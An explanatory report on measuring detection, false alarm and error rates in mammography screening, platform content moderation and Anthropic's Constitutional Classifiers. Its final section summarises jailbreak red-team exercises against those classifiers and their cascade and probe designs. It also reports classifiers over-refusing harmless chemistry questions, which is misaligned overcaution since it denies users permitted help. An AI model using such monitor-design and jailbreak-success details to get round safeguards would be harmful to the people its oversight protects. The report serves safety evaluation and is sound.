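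Detection figures alone can be just as misleading. In Lehman and colleagues' study, 97.1% of radiologists achieved the recommended detection rate, but only 63.0% achieved the recommended specificity and 59.0% the recommended callback rate. An audit that measured only detection would have passed many radiologists who called back too many healthy women.

The number of cancers found per 1,000 screening examinations must be interpreted even more carefully, because it varies with the patients. *Breast imaging at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital*, an audit of a South African hospital, reported 48 callbacks and 11 cancers in 808 screening examinations. That is 13.6 cancers per 1,000, well over twice the American average, although the callback rate was half as high. But 34% of the women had already been treated for breast cancer, so the group was at much higher risk. The 95% confidence interval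 is also wide, from about 7 to 24 per 1,000, because the audit found only 11 cancers.

Small numbers generally make it hard to judge individual readers, as *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* points out. Federal rules require a radiologist to read at least 960 mammograms in two years, or 480 a year. If these were all screening examinations with the average results above, they would include about three cancers a year, and the radiologist would miss one roughly every two and a half years. It would take more than ten years to reach 30 cancers. Even then, if the radiologist caught 26 of the 30, the 95% confidence interval for the share of cancers caught would run from 69% to 96%.

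The callback rate is easier to estimate, because every examination contributes to it. After a year of 480 examinations, a radiologist with a callback rate of 11.6% would have an interval of about 9% to 15%. That interval is nearly as wide as the difference in specificity between the Consortium's 25th and 75th percentile radiologists, 85.8% and 92%. The Consortium published the distribution of detection rates only for the 104 radiologists whose examinations included at least 30 cancers. An AI classifier screens far more items than any radiologist, but its operator can also have too few cases when estimating detection for one rare type of harm or one little-used language.

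### Rare cancers are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even when the images are equally difficult. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it with a laboratory baggage-screening task, varying how often a target appeared. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

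One explanation, given in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, is that when nearly every image has been harmless, searchers inspect less of the next one before deciding that it is harmless too. They may also raise their threshold for reporting a target, in which case false alarms should fall as misses rise.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether the effect also occurs in a working clinic. They took 50 mammograms with confirmed or retrospectively visible cancers and 50 from women who had remained free of cancer for at least two years. Over nine months, they added these to the normal workload at a Boston hospital under fictitious names. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists read the test cases, one radiologist per case, and none reported recognising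 a case as a test. They missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%.

Nine months later, six of the radiologists each read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, this time knowing they were in a study. On average, they missed 12% of the same cancers. Of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, all six radiologists found the same seven, and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was higher in the laboratory (27%) than in the clinic (20%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

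The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers, and they read the cases in one sitting. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which would make its higher miss rate harder to explain by anything other than prevalence. That is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out fatigue or interruptions as causes. Not all other experiments have found the same effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses at low prevalence, possibly because its task was fairly easy.

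The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes in another set of experiments, and only one improved detection of rare targets. That change gave people short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on their answers, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known test items did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

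The people who review a software classifier's flags may become less attentive when harm is rare, though a classifier with a fixed threshold doesn't have this problem. In the chatbot example, harmful conversations are rarer among the flags than cancer was in the Boston clinic. Reviewers should therefore receive known-answer test cases only occasionally. A test session in which half the conversations are harmful would probably overstate how many the reviewers catch on an ordinary day. Evans and colleagues suggested that clinics could use their method of inserting cases as a routine audit, because clinics could then measure detection without waiting for patients to fall ill.

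### The MASAI trial

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used interval cancers to evaluate AI-supported screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two methods of reading mammograms and later excluded 19 from the analysis. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, the AI program Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also helped radiologists detect suspicious findings. The trial therefore measured the combined performance of the software and the radiologists, not the accuracy of the software alone.

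*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the trial's three published analyses. In an interim analysis of 80,033 women, the callback rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it, and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. In the full trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Their reading workload was 44.2% lower with AI.

Those results did not show whether the lighter reading had missed other cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* by counting interval cancers until the next screening round or for two years after a woman's last scheduled screen. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives group sizes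 of 53,043 and 52,872, so these rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers.

The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so AI-supported reading would pass if the data ruled out a rate more than 20% higher than the control group's, and it narrowly passed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported the result as a 12% reduction. The interval is also compatible with no reduction or a modest increase, so the trial provides strong evidence that AI support did not greatly increase misses but only weak evidence that it reduced them.

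The detection rate was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the gain comes from the roughly 75 to 80 extra cancers found at screening, since there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If the control group had similar cancers that its radiologists overlooked, most of them had not been diagnosed by the end of follow-up. They might be found at a later screen, or they might never have caused illness, in which case finding them is overdiagnosis. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, considers a real benefit more likely because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sánchez notes that none of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths.

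Detection rates from different programmes are comparable only if the follow-up periods, callback rates and patients are similar. MASAI followed women for longer than the Consortium's American study did, so more cancers had time to appear and count as misses. Its radiologists also called back about 2% of women, compared with 11.6% in the American study. The lower detection rate in MASAI's control group therefore doesn't show that Swedish radiologists read mammograms less well than the Americans.

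The registry method is also slow. Gommers and colleagues published in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined the trial, and a developer may release new versions of its software in that time. Testing a new version on old images is faster, but the result depends on which cancers the test includes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of one mammography program on past examinations. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% for the older version. It gave that score to 44.5% of interval cancers, which the original screening had not found, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

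## Social media moderation: measuring the harmful content that filters miss

Many of the posts that platforms' filters miss stay visible, so reviewers can estimate how much harmful content gets through by sampling what users see, even without an equivalent of a cancer registry. Facebook and YouTube both publish such estimates. Platforms also publish several figures that are easier to produce and easy to mistake for a detection rate.

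### From counting removals to sampling views

Platforms' voluntary transparency reports often consisted of counts, such as the number of posts removed. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) explains why such counts are hard to interpret. If a platform removes more hate speech than last year, its users may be posting more of it, its moderators may be catching a larger share, or its rules may have changed. A count also gives every post the same weight, however many people saw it. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) argued that a piece of hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes is far worse than one seen ten times in half an hour.

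Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, therefore estimates what it calls prevalence, the share of all content views that go to content breaking its rules. This is residual prevalence weighted by views. If post j receives Cⱼ views, and Yⱼ is 1 when the post breaks the rules and 0 when it doesn't, then

prevalence = Σ Cⱼ Yⱼ / Σ Cⱼ.

In its explanation of the metric, Meta says that its staff sample views and label the whole post behind each one. A second person may check the label, and a third decides if the first two disagree. Meta publishes a 95% range, or only an upper limit for violations so rare that the sample contains too few examples. The estimate covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, but not private messages.

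YouTube's violative view rate works in much the same way. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, reviewers judge the videos from a sample of views, and the rate excludes spam. When YouTube (2021) introduced the measure, it put the rate at 0.16% to 0.18%, more than 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017. The rate depends on the rules as well as the videos. Stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised it in early 2025, according to Google's log of *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

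Neither measure is a detection rate. Facebook (2019) listed four reasons why people see harmful content: Facebook finds it only after they have seen it, they see it while it waits for review, a reviewer wrongly leaves it up, or nobody detects or reports it. Prevalence combines all four. It also rises when users post more harmful content. If they post twice as much and the filter catches the same proportion, prevalence roughly doubles. Prevalence can also fall without better detection if the platform shows doubtful posts to fewer people, as Facebook does.

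According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026, from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025. With a simple random sample, reviewers would have to label about 1.15 million views to get a 95% interval that narrow. Harmful content is much rarer in the earlier chatbot example, where only one unflagged conversation in two million is harmful, compared with about one violation in 1,300 views here.

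### Why the proactive rate is not a detection rate

The proactive rate is the share of removed content that the platform found before any user reported it. Facebook's rate for hate speech rose from 23.6%, when it began reporting the figure, to over 97% in 2021. The rate excludes hate speech that was never removed, so the 2021 figure does not mean that Facebook caught 97% of all hate speech.

Suppose users publish 10,000 hateful posts. The platform's software finds 970, users report another 30, and the platform removes all 1,000. Nobody reports the other 9,000, which stay up. The software found 970 of the 1,000 removed posts, a proactive rate of 97%, but only 970 of the 10,000 hateful posts, a detection rate of 9.7%. If users stopped reporting posts, the proactive rate would rise to 100%, even though the software would still find the same 970.

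Facebook accepted this limitation. In 2021, journalists were using leaked documents to question how well its technology dealt with hate speech. Facebook's vice president of integrity replied in a post, Rosen (2021), *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and that prevalence was the most important measure. He put the prevalence of hate speech at 0.05% of views.

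The proactive rate sets a ceiling on the detection rate, because both have the same numerator and the detection rate's denominator also includes the posts nobody found. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, develops this argument. In its example, automated systems remove a million items, and the platform later removes another 140,000 that the systems had left up and users reported. Even if all the automated removals were correct, the detection rate could not exceed 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%. A platform aiming for 95% would know it had missed its target without sampling any posts. But the calculation must include every route by which the platform removes violating content, because leaving out correct removals by another system makes the ceiling too low.

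### Stratified sampling

Reviewers can estimate the detection rate more efficiently than with a plain random sample if they divide traffic into groups, or strata, by classifier score and sample each group separately. Suppose a platform handles 10 million items and reviewers read 1,000 from each of three groups.

| Group | Items | Items read | Harmful items found | Estimated harmful items in group |
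| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 50,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged, score near the threshold | 200,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 800 |
| Not flagged, low score | 9,750,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 to about 29,250 |

Each flagged item in the sample stands for 50 items, each near-threshold item for 200, and each low-scoring item for 9,750. The classifier has therefore caught about 1,000 harmful items and missed about 800 near the threshold. If the low-scoring group contains no harm, the detection rate is 1,000 / 1,800, or about 56%. But by the rule of three, a sample of 1,000 items with no harm is compatible with a harm rate of up to 0.3% in that group. That would add 29,250 misses and lower the detection rate to 1,000 / 31,050, or about 3%.

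One harmful item in the low-scoring sample would have put the estimate at about 9%. The uncertainty is even wider because 20 and 4 are also small counts. Finding four harmful items in 1,000 is consistent with about 220 to 2,000 misses near the threshold.

The sample is still useful because it found 800 likely misses in a group small enough to investigate. If there were 1,800 harmful items in total, a plain random sample of 3,000 items would probably have contained none of them. To narrow the range, reviewers should spend most of their remaining time on the low-scoring group. If they read 30,000 low-scoring items and found none that were harmful, the upper limit would fall to 975 misses and the lower end of the range would rise from 3% to about 36%.

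If traffic is divided by the classifier's own score and attackers invent a kind of harm that the classifier doesn't recognise, those items score low and end up in the group that reviewers sample at the lowest rate. Dividing traffic by a separately built model's score would help, provided the two models don't miss the same harms.

Pinterest takes this approach further by giving every item its own probability of selection (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Items with more views and higher risk scores are more likely to enter the daily sample, but a small constant in the formula gives low-scoring items a chance too. The analysts divide each sampled item's contribution by its probability of selection, so an item that was ten times as likely as another to be sampled counts a tenth as much.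 Inaccurate risk scores therefore make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

Large language models do most of Pinterest's labelling, and people check a random subset of the labels. The system processes more than a million items a day at about 5% of the cost of human review. Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so reports would have been a poor way to estimate it. But Pinterest keeps the prevalence figures for sensitive categories confidential, so outsiders can assess the method but not those results.

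### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires companies to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break these indicators down by official EU language. The law doesn't define accuracy, and Wei and colleagues warned that its literal meaning, the share of all decisions that are correct, would be misleading. If one item in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that flags nothing is 99.99% accurate. They argued for reporting precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the detection rate) instead.

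The European Commission later issued a common template for companies to report accuracy, precision and recall and describe how they calculated them. Many earlier reports didn't explain their methods clearly, as *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) noted. The first reports using the template cover the second half of 2025. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the figures from eight large platforms. These figures appear below, with an added column calculated from the other three.

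| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of evaluated items that broke the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | At most about 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | At most about 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About three-quarters |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | None possible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
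| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 59% |

The last column follows from the definitions, if a platform calculated all three measures on the same items. Write a for accuracy, p for precision, r for recall and t for correct catches as a share of all items evaluated. False alarms are then t(1/p − 1) and misses are t(1/r − 1). Together they make up all the errors, so

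t = (1 − a) / (1/p + 1/r − 2),

and the share of items that broke the rules is t / r.

The platforms evidently evaluated very different collections of content. Nearly everything in TikTok's collection appears to have broken the rules, unlike in ordinary traffic. TikTok may have evaluated mainly content that its systems had already flagged. If so, its 93.8% figure leaves out most of what they missed. Facebook's 52% looks much worse but may come from a more realistic sample. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same items, because precision of 94% and recall of 95% would make accuracy at least about 90%. They may be averages over different categories or countries.

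Some of this confusion likely comes from the template's request for recall "for automatically removed content", since recall also depends on the violations a company left up. YouTube's recall of 0.15% for user content is hard to reconcile with its 2021 statement that automated systems flagged 94% of violating content. The 94% probably covers only content that YouTube had identified as violating, as a proactive rate does, but that still doesn't explain a recall as low as 0.15%.

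The language breakdowns are also incomplete. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Trujillo and colleagues compared the reports with a public EU database in which platforms must record individual moderation decisions. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content for breaking its terms, but the database contained about 170,000. The comparison can't show which source is wrong, so ranking platforms by their published figures is risky.

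Agarwal and colleagues also point out that the law makes platforms disclose the accuracy they achieved but doesn't make them set a target beforehand, so no published figure counts as a failure. A platform may also define accuracy as the share of its decisions not overturned on appeal, and it could then improve its figure by rejecting more appeals.

### What appeals reveal about false alarms

Appeals bring in information from people outside the moderation team, who often know a post's context better than the reviewer. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users in the EU appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal procedures and that platforms reversed 30% of them.

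The share of all moderation decisions that were wrong could differ from 30%. People who think they have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal than spammers do, which would make the reversal rate higher than the overall error rate. But many people with good grounds for complaint never appeal. They may not know they can, not care enough about one deleted comment, or expect to lose. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta also doesn't allow appeals in cases of extreme safety concern, so its appeal figures contain no evidence about mistakes in those cases.

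Agarwal and colleagues propose using successful appeals as a minimum count of mistakes. If a platform makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 of them on appeal, at least 4.7% were wrong, assuming every reversal corrected a mistake. A platform that had promised an error rate below 3% would have broken its promise, regardless of who appealed. Some reversals may be goodwill gestures or rest on new evidence, but these would have to make up more than 36% of reversals to bring the confirmed error rate down to 3%. A low reversal count doesn't show that the platform makes few mistakes, because it may only mean that few people appealed or that reviewers were reluctant to overturn decisions.

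If appeal reviewers misapply a rule in the same way as the original classifier, they will uphold its mistakes. The Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute to an independent body, and in the first half of 2025 these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases concerning Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. But they reviewed only about 1,800 disputes, brought by unusually persistent users. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, called the system "Europe's best-kept-secret". SpaceDaily reported that the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes because YouTube hadn't supplied the content.

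### Anthropic's counts without denominators

Anthropic publishes similar counts for its Claude models. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals for January to June 2026. Appeals equaled about 3.5% of bans, and about 10.6% of appeals succeeded.

If the appeals all concern bans from the same six months and the reversals corrected real mistakes, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts, or 0.37% of all the accounts it banned. The counts give no useful upper limit. If the people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would be mistakes. The true figure could be much lower, because people who run networks of fake accounts may not bother to appeal.

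Anthropic doesn't list the total number of accounts alongside these counts, so readers can't calculate what share of users it bans or how often it bans innocent ones. They also can't calculate a detection rate. The bans cover breaches of several policies, including the rules on which countries may use Claude, so the number of bans doesn't measure how much harmful content Anthropic's classifiers caught.

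The child safety figures reveal more about how the detection methods compare. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases. Of these, 12,614 came from matching the digital fingerprints of uploaded images against those of known abuse images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones. The classifier therefore contributed about 13% of reports. Fingerprint matching alone would probably have missed most of that material, and the amount that both methods missed is unknown.

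Anthropic also reports under the Digital Services Act, but only for the parts of its Claude.ai service that the law covers. The overview of its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which covers May to December 2025, says the format of the official templates is "not always suitable" for such a service. The overview describes classifiers, built from Claude models, that monitor conversations for particular kinds of harm, but gives no error rates. Anthropic publishes the completed templates separately.

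### Meta raises its thresholds

In January 2025, Meta publicly chose to accept fewer detections in exchange for fewer false alarms. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company had been removing millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that, excluding large spam attacks, one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. It turned off automated systems that made too many errors, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. It also relied more on user reports to find less severe violations.

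Meta said this halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March. Its next report, *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), put the reduction at more than 75%. SMEX, a digital rights group, objected that the improvement came partly from looking for fewer violations. Arithmetically, the objection is fair. If a platform makes a million removals with 85% precision, 150,000 are mistakes. If it makes half as many removals with the same precision, 75,000 are mistakes, although its judgement hasn't improved.

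Precision figures would distinguish the two, and Meta began publishing them for its worldwide removals later that year. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 they were about 91% and 92%. The estimate for December 2024 implies precision of 80% to 90%. Meta's judgement has therefore probably improved somewhat, but by much less than a 75% reduction in mistakes suggests. The comparison is rough, because the December estimate left out some spam removals and the 75% applied only to the United States.

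In its reports on these changes, Meta said that prevalence had stayed largely the same for most kinds of violation. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was an exception.

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and procedures |
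| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Measured prevalence tripled in a year and a half, but Meta attributes most of the jump in the third quarter of 2025 to how reviewers labelled the samples. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the same explanation for an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) reported a similar effect.

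Small changes in labelling can have effects of this size when violations are rare. Suppose 0.1% of views really are violations, and reviewers recognise 90% of them but also wrongly label 0.1% of harmless views as violations. They will report a prevalence of about 0.19%, nearly double the true figure. Dobi and colleagues give the standard correction:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f),

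where r is the reviewers' detection rate and f their false alarm rate. Using it requires separate tests of the reviewers, and at low prevalence even a slight error in f makes a large difference to the result.

Meta's explanation is therefore plausible, but it does not show how much of the rise came from the higher thresholds. Meta could have answered this by having reviewers label the same sample under both the old and new procedures. The question will come up again, because Meta announced in March 2026 that it would start using AI tools to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect the change.

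## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: detection, refusals and computing cost

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block requests for help with chemical, biological and other weapons of mass destruction. The company has published figures on how many attacks the classifiers stop, how many ordinary requests they refuse and how much computing they need. The detection figures come from tests, most of them run before launch. Some of the refusal figures come from live traffic, where nobody knows how many harmful requests got through.

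### Training a classifier from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. It was based on a "constitution", a plain-English list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. For chemical weapons, the constitution lists acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining school chemistry as harmless. A language model without safety training wrote requests and replies for the harmful and harmless categories, and software translated and reworded them for variety. Anthropic then trained its classifiers on these examples, along with harmless ones from contractors. When a new danger appears, the company can add a rule and generate examples without waiting for real cases.

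Adding the examples generated from the harmless list improved detection by more than 40% in one experiment. A classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can use a lower threshold without raising more false alarms, so it catches more harmful content.

This version had separate input and output classifiers. The input classifier read the whole request. After every token (a word or part of a word) of the reply, the output classifier re-estimated the probability that the complete reply would be harmful, and the system stopped the reply once the estimate exceeded the threshold. A harmless 600-token reply could therefore trigger a false alarm at any of 600 points.

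The system may also stop a reply too late. In a test on about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, it blocked 96.7%, but in 117 of the blocked attempts another language model judged that the part already shown was harmful. Counting those as misses lowers the detection rate to about 95.5%.

### Tests before launch

Sharma and colleagues first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. They estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports submitted contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nine contained answers to more than six questions at that level.

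The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. The test therefore showed that a very strict classifier can withstand determined attackers, but it did not show that a usable one can. Attackers' success also depended heavily on the question. Only four reports answered the hardest question in half the detail, while more than 30 answered the easiest, so different questions would have produced a different result.

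Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons and tested it on synthetic jailbreak attempts. Claude blocked 14% of the attempts on its own and 95.6% with the classifiers. The classifiers stopped about 95% of the attempts that would have succeeded against Claude alone. These rates may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the thresholds that maximised detection on their jailbreak dataset while keeping false alarms below set limits.

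To measure added refusals, Anthropic ran the system on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic's February 2025 announcement described this increase as not statistically significant. But if the classifiers caused all 19 additional refusals and nothing else changed, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 0.23 to 0.59 points, which excludes zero. The experiment replayed past conversations, so it did not measure refusals in live use.

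Sharma and colleagues calculated the added computing cost of 23.7% from the average length of 1,000 real exchanges and Anthropic's prices per token, assuming an efficient implementation. The average request was 19,323 tokens long and the average reply 607. The input classifier therefore read about 97% of the tokens the two classifiers processed, and long requests accounted for nearly all of the extra cost.

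Anthropic also opened a set of chemical-weapons classifiers to public attack for a week in February 2025. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Of the 339 who got past the first of eight questions, four answered all eight, none of them in the first five days. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the test, whereas in normal use it could have repaired them. An automatic grader also gave participants quicker feedback than a real attacker would get.

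In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new classifiers that initially covered only biological weapons. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives several block rates for the release candidate.

| Test set | Blocked |
| --- | --- |
| Known jailbreak techniques applied to 25 harmful biology questions, 10,000 examples | 99.7% |
| Successful attacks collected from an earlier bug bounty | 98.3% |
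| VCT, a public test of practical virology | 72.3% |
| WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to weapons | 64.6% |

VCT and WMDP leave out the most dangerous questions, so Anthropic didn't expect or want the classifiers to block everything in them. The 99.7% figure is also limited, because the 10,000 examples are variations on only 25 questions. None of these sets is a sample of what attackers ask.

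### One average, several false alarm rates

Most Claude.ai conversations have nothing to do with chemistry, so an average over all of them mainly reflects how the classifiers treat other subjects. Sharma and colleagues also tested the classifiers on harmless chemistry questions. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of those from MMLU, a broad test of language models' general knowledge, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Of 1,000 ordinary chatbot conversations about chemistry, Claude itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%.

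The overall false alarm rate is an average weighted by each subject's share of traffic:

overall rate = Σ wₖ fₖ,

where wₖ is the share of harmless conversations on subject k and fₖ is the false alarm rate for that subject. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an expert chemistry question. At a rate of 26.05%, such questions add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall figure. If the classifier deteriorated and began refusing half of them, an overall rate of 0.38% would rise to about 0.40%. A sample of 5,000 conversations would include about five expert chemistry questions, so the change would amount to roughly one extra refusal.

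A chemist would notice much sooner. Someone who asked ten such questions would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm at the original rate, assuming independent errors. Examination questions aren't a sample of what chemists ask Claude, so the true rate for chemists may be higher or lower. An operator can measure it with about 300 harmless expert questions, which are enough to estimate a rate near 26% to within five points.

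At a fixed detection rate, larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on both examinations. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the smaller ones didn't understand enough chemistry to tell difficult questions from dangerous ones. Classifiers have since improved, but users still complained about false alarms in 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that even the question "What is protein?" triggered a filter.

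### Screening in two stages

A two-stage system saves computing because a cheap classifier selects the conversations that an expensive one reads. Suppose the cheap classifier needs 1% of the computing that the main model uses, and passes on 5% of traffic. The expensive classifier needs 25% of the main model's computing for each conversation it reads. Averaged over all traffic, the cost is

1% + 5% × 25% = 2.25%.

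Running the more compute-intensive second classifier on all traffic would add 25% to compute use. Screening traffic with a lighter first classifier reduces this overhead, by an amount that depends on how much traffic the first classifier passes on. If a change in what users ask raised that share from 5% to 20%, the total overhead would rise to 6%, so operators need to monitor the share as a measure of throughput.

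The arrangement loses some detection, because the system blocks a harmful conversation only if both classifiers flag it. If the cheap classifier flags 98% of harmful conversations and the expensive one flags 97% of those it receives, together they catch

98% × 97% ≈ 95%.

Out of 100 harmful conversations, the first classifier, which uses less computing power, fails to pass on two, and the second misses about three of the rest, so together they catch about 95. This calculation requires the second classifier's 97% detection rate to be measured on harmful conversations that the first has passed on. If the operator instead tested each classifier separately on all 100, the combined rate could be anywhere from 95% to 97%, depending on how many conversations both miss.

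As in the earlier chatbot example, the classifier that uses more compute also removes most of the false alarms, so the one that uses less can have a low threshold without causing many refusals.

A failure of the first classifier, which uses less computing power than the second, is easy to overlook. If its detection rate fell from 98% to 50%, the whole system would catch 48.5% of harmful conversations, while the second classifier could still flag 97% of the harmful conversations it received. Reviewers who checked only those conversations would see nothing wrong with the second classifier's accuracy. Known-answer tests need to go through the first classifier to expose such a failure.

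### The 2026 system

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs: separate input and output classifiers, as in the first version; a single exchange classifier that reads each reply together with its request; a two-stage cascade; and the final system. They counted a red-team attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

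| Design | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on live traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier was more robust but increased compute by half. The cascade reduced compute by running a small classifier on all traffic and passing about 10% of it to the large one. The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one, so together they used 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43%, of the compute needed to run the large one on all traffic. The small classifier accounted for 77% of that total, so passing on less traffic would have saved little, and Anthropic needed a way to screen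 all traffic with less compute.

It found one in a linear probe, which multiplies the guarded model's internal activations by learned weights and adds up the results. The model has already computed the activations to write its reply. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In training, they averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one isolated high score would not count as a detection. When the probe passes a conversation on, the system combines both scores:

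final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The probe accounts for a negligible share of the compute. The cascade's figures imply that the large classifier would use about 64 units on the table's scale if it read everything. It reads only 5.5%, which takes about 3.5 units, the same as the reported total for the final system.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the final system uses more than 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier. Compared with separate classifiers, it uses about 29 times less. When Anthropic announced the system in January 2026, it put the added computation at roughly 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. That figure is not directly comparable with the first version's 23.7%, which was relative to the computation needed to run a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

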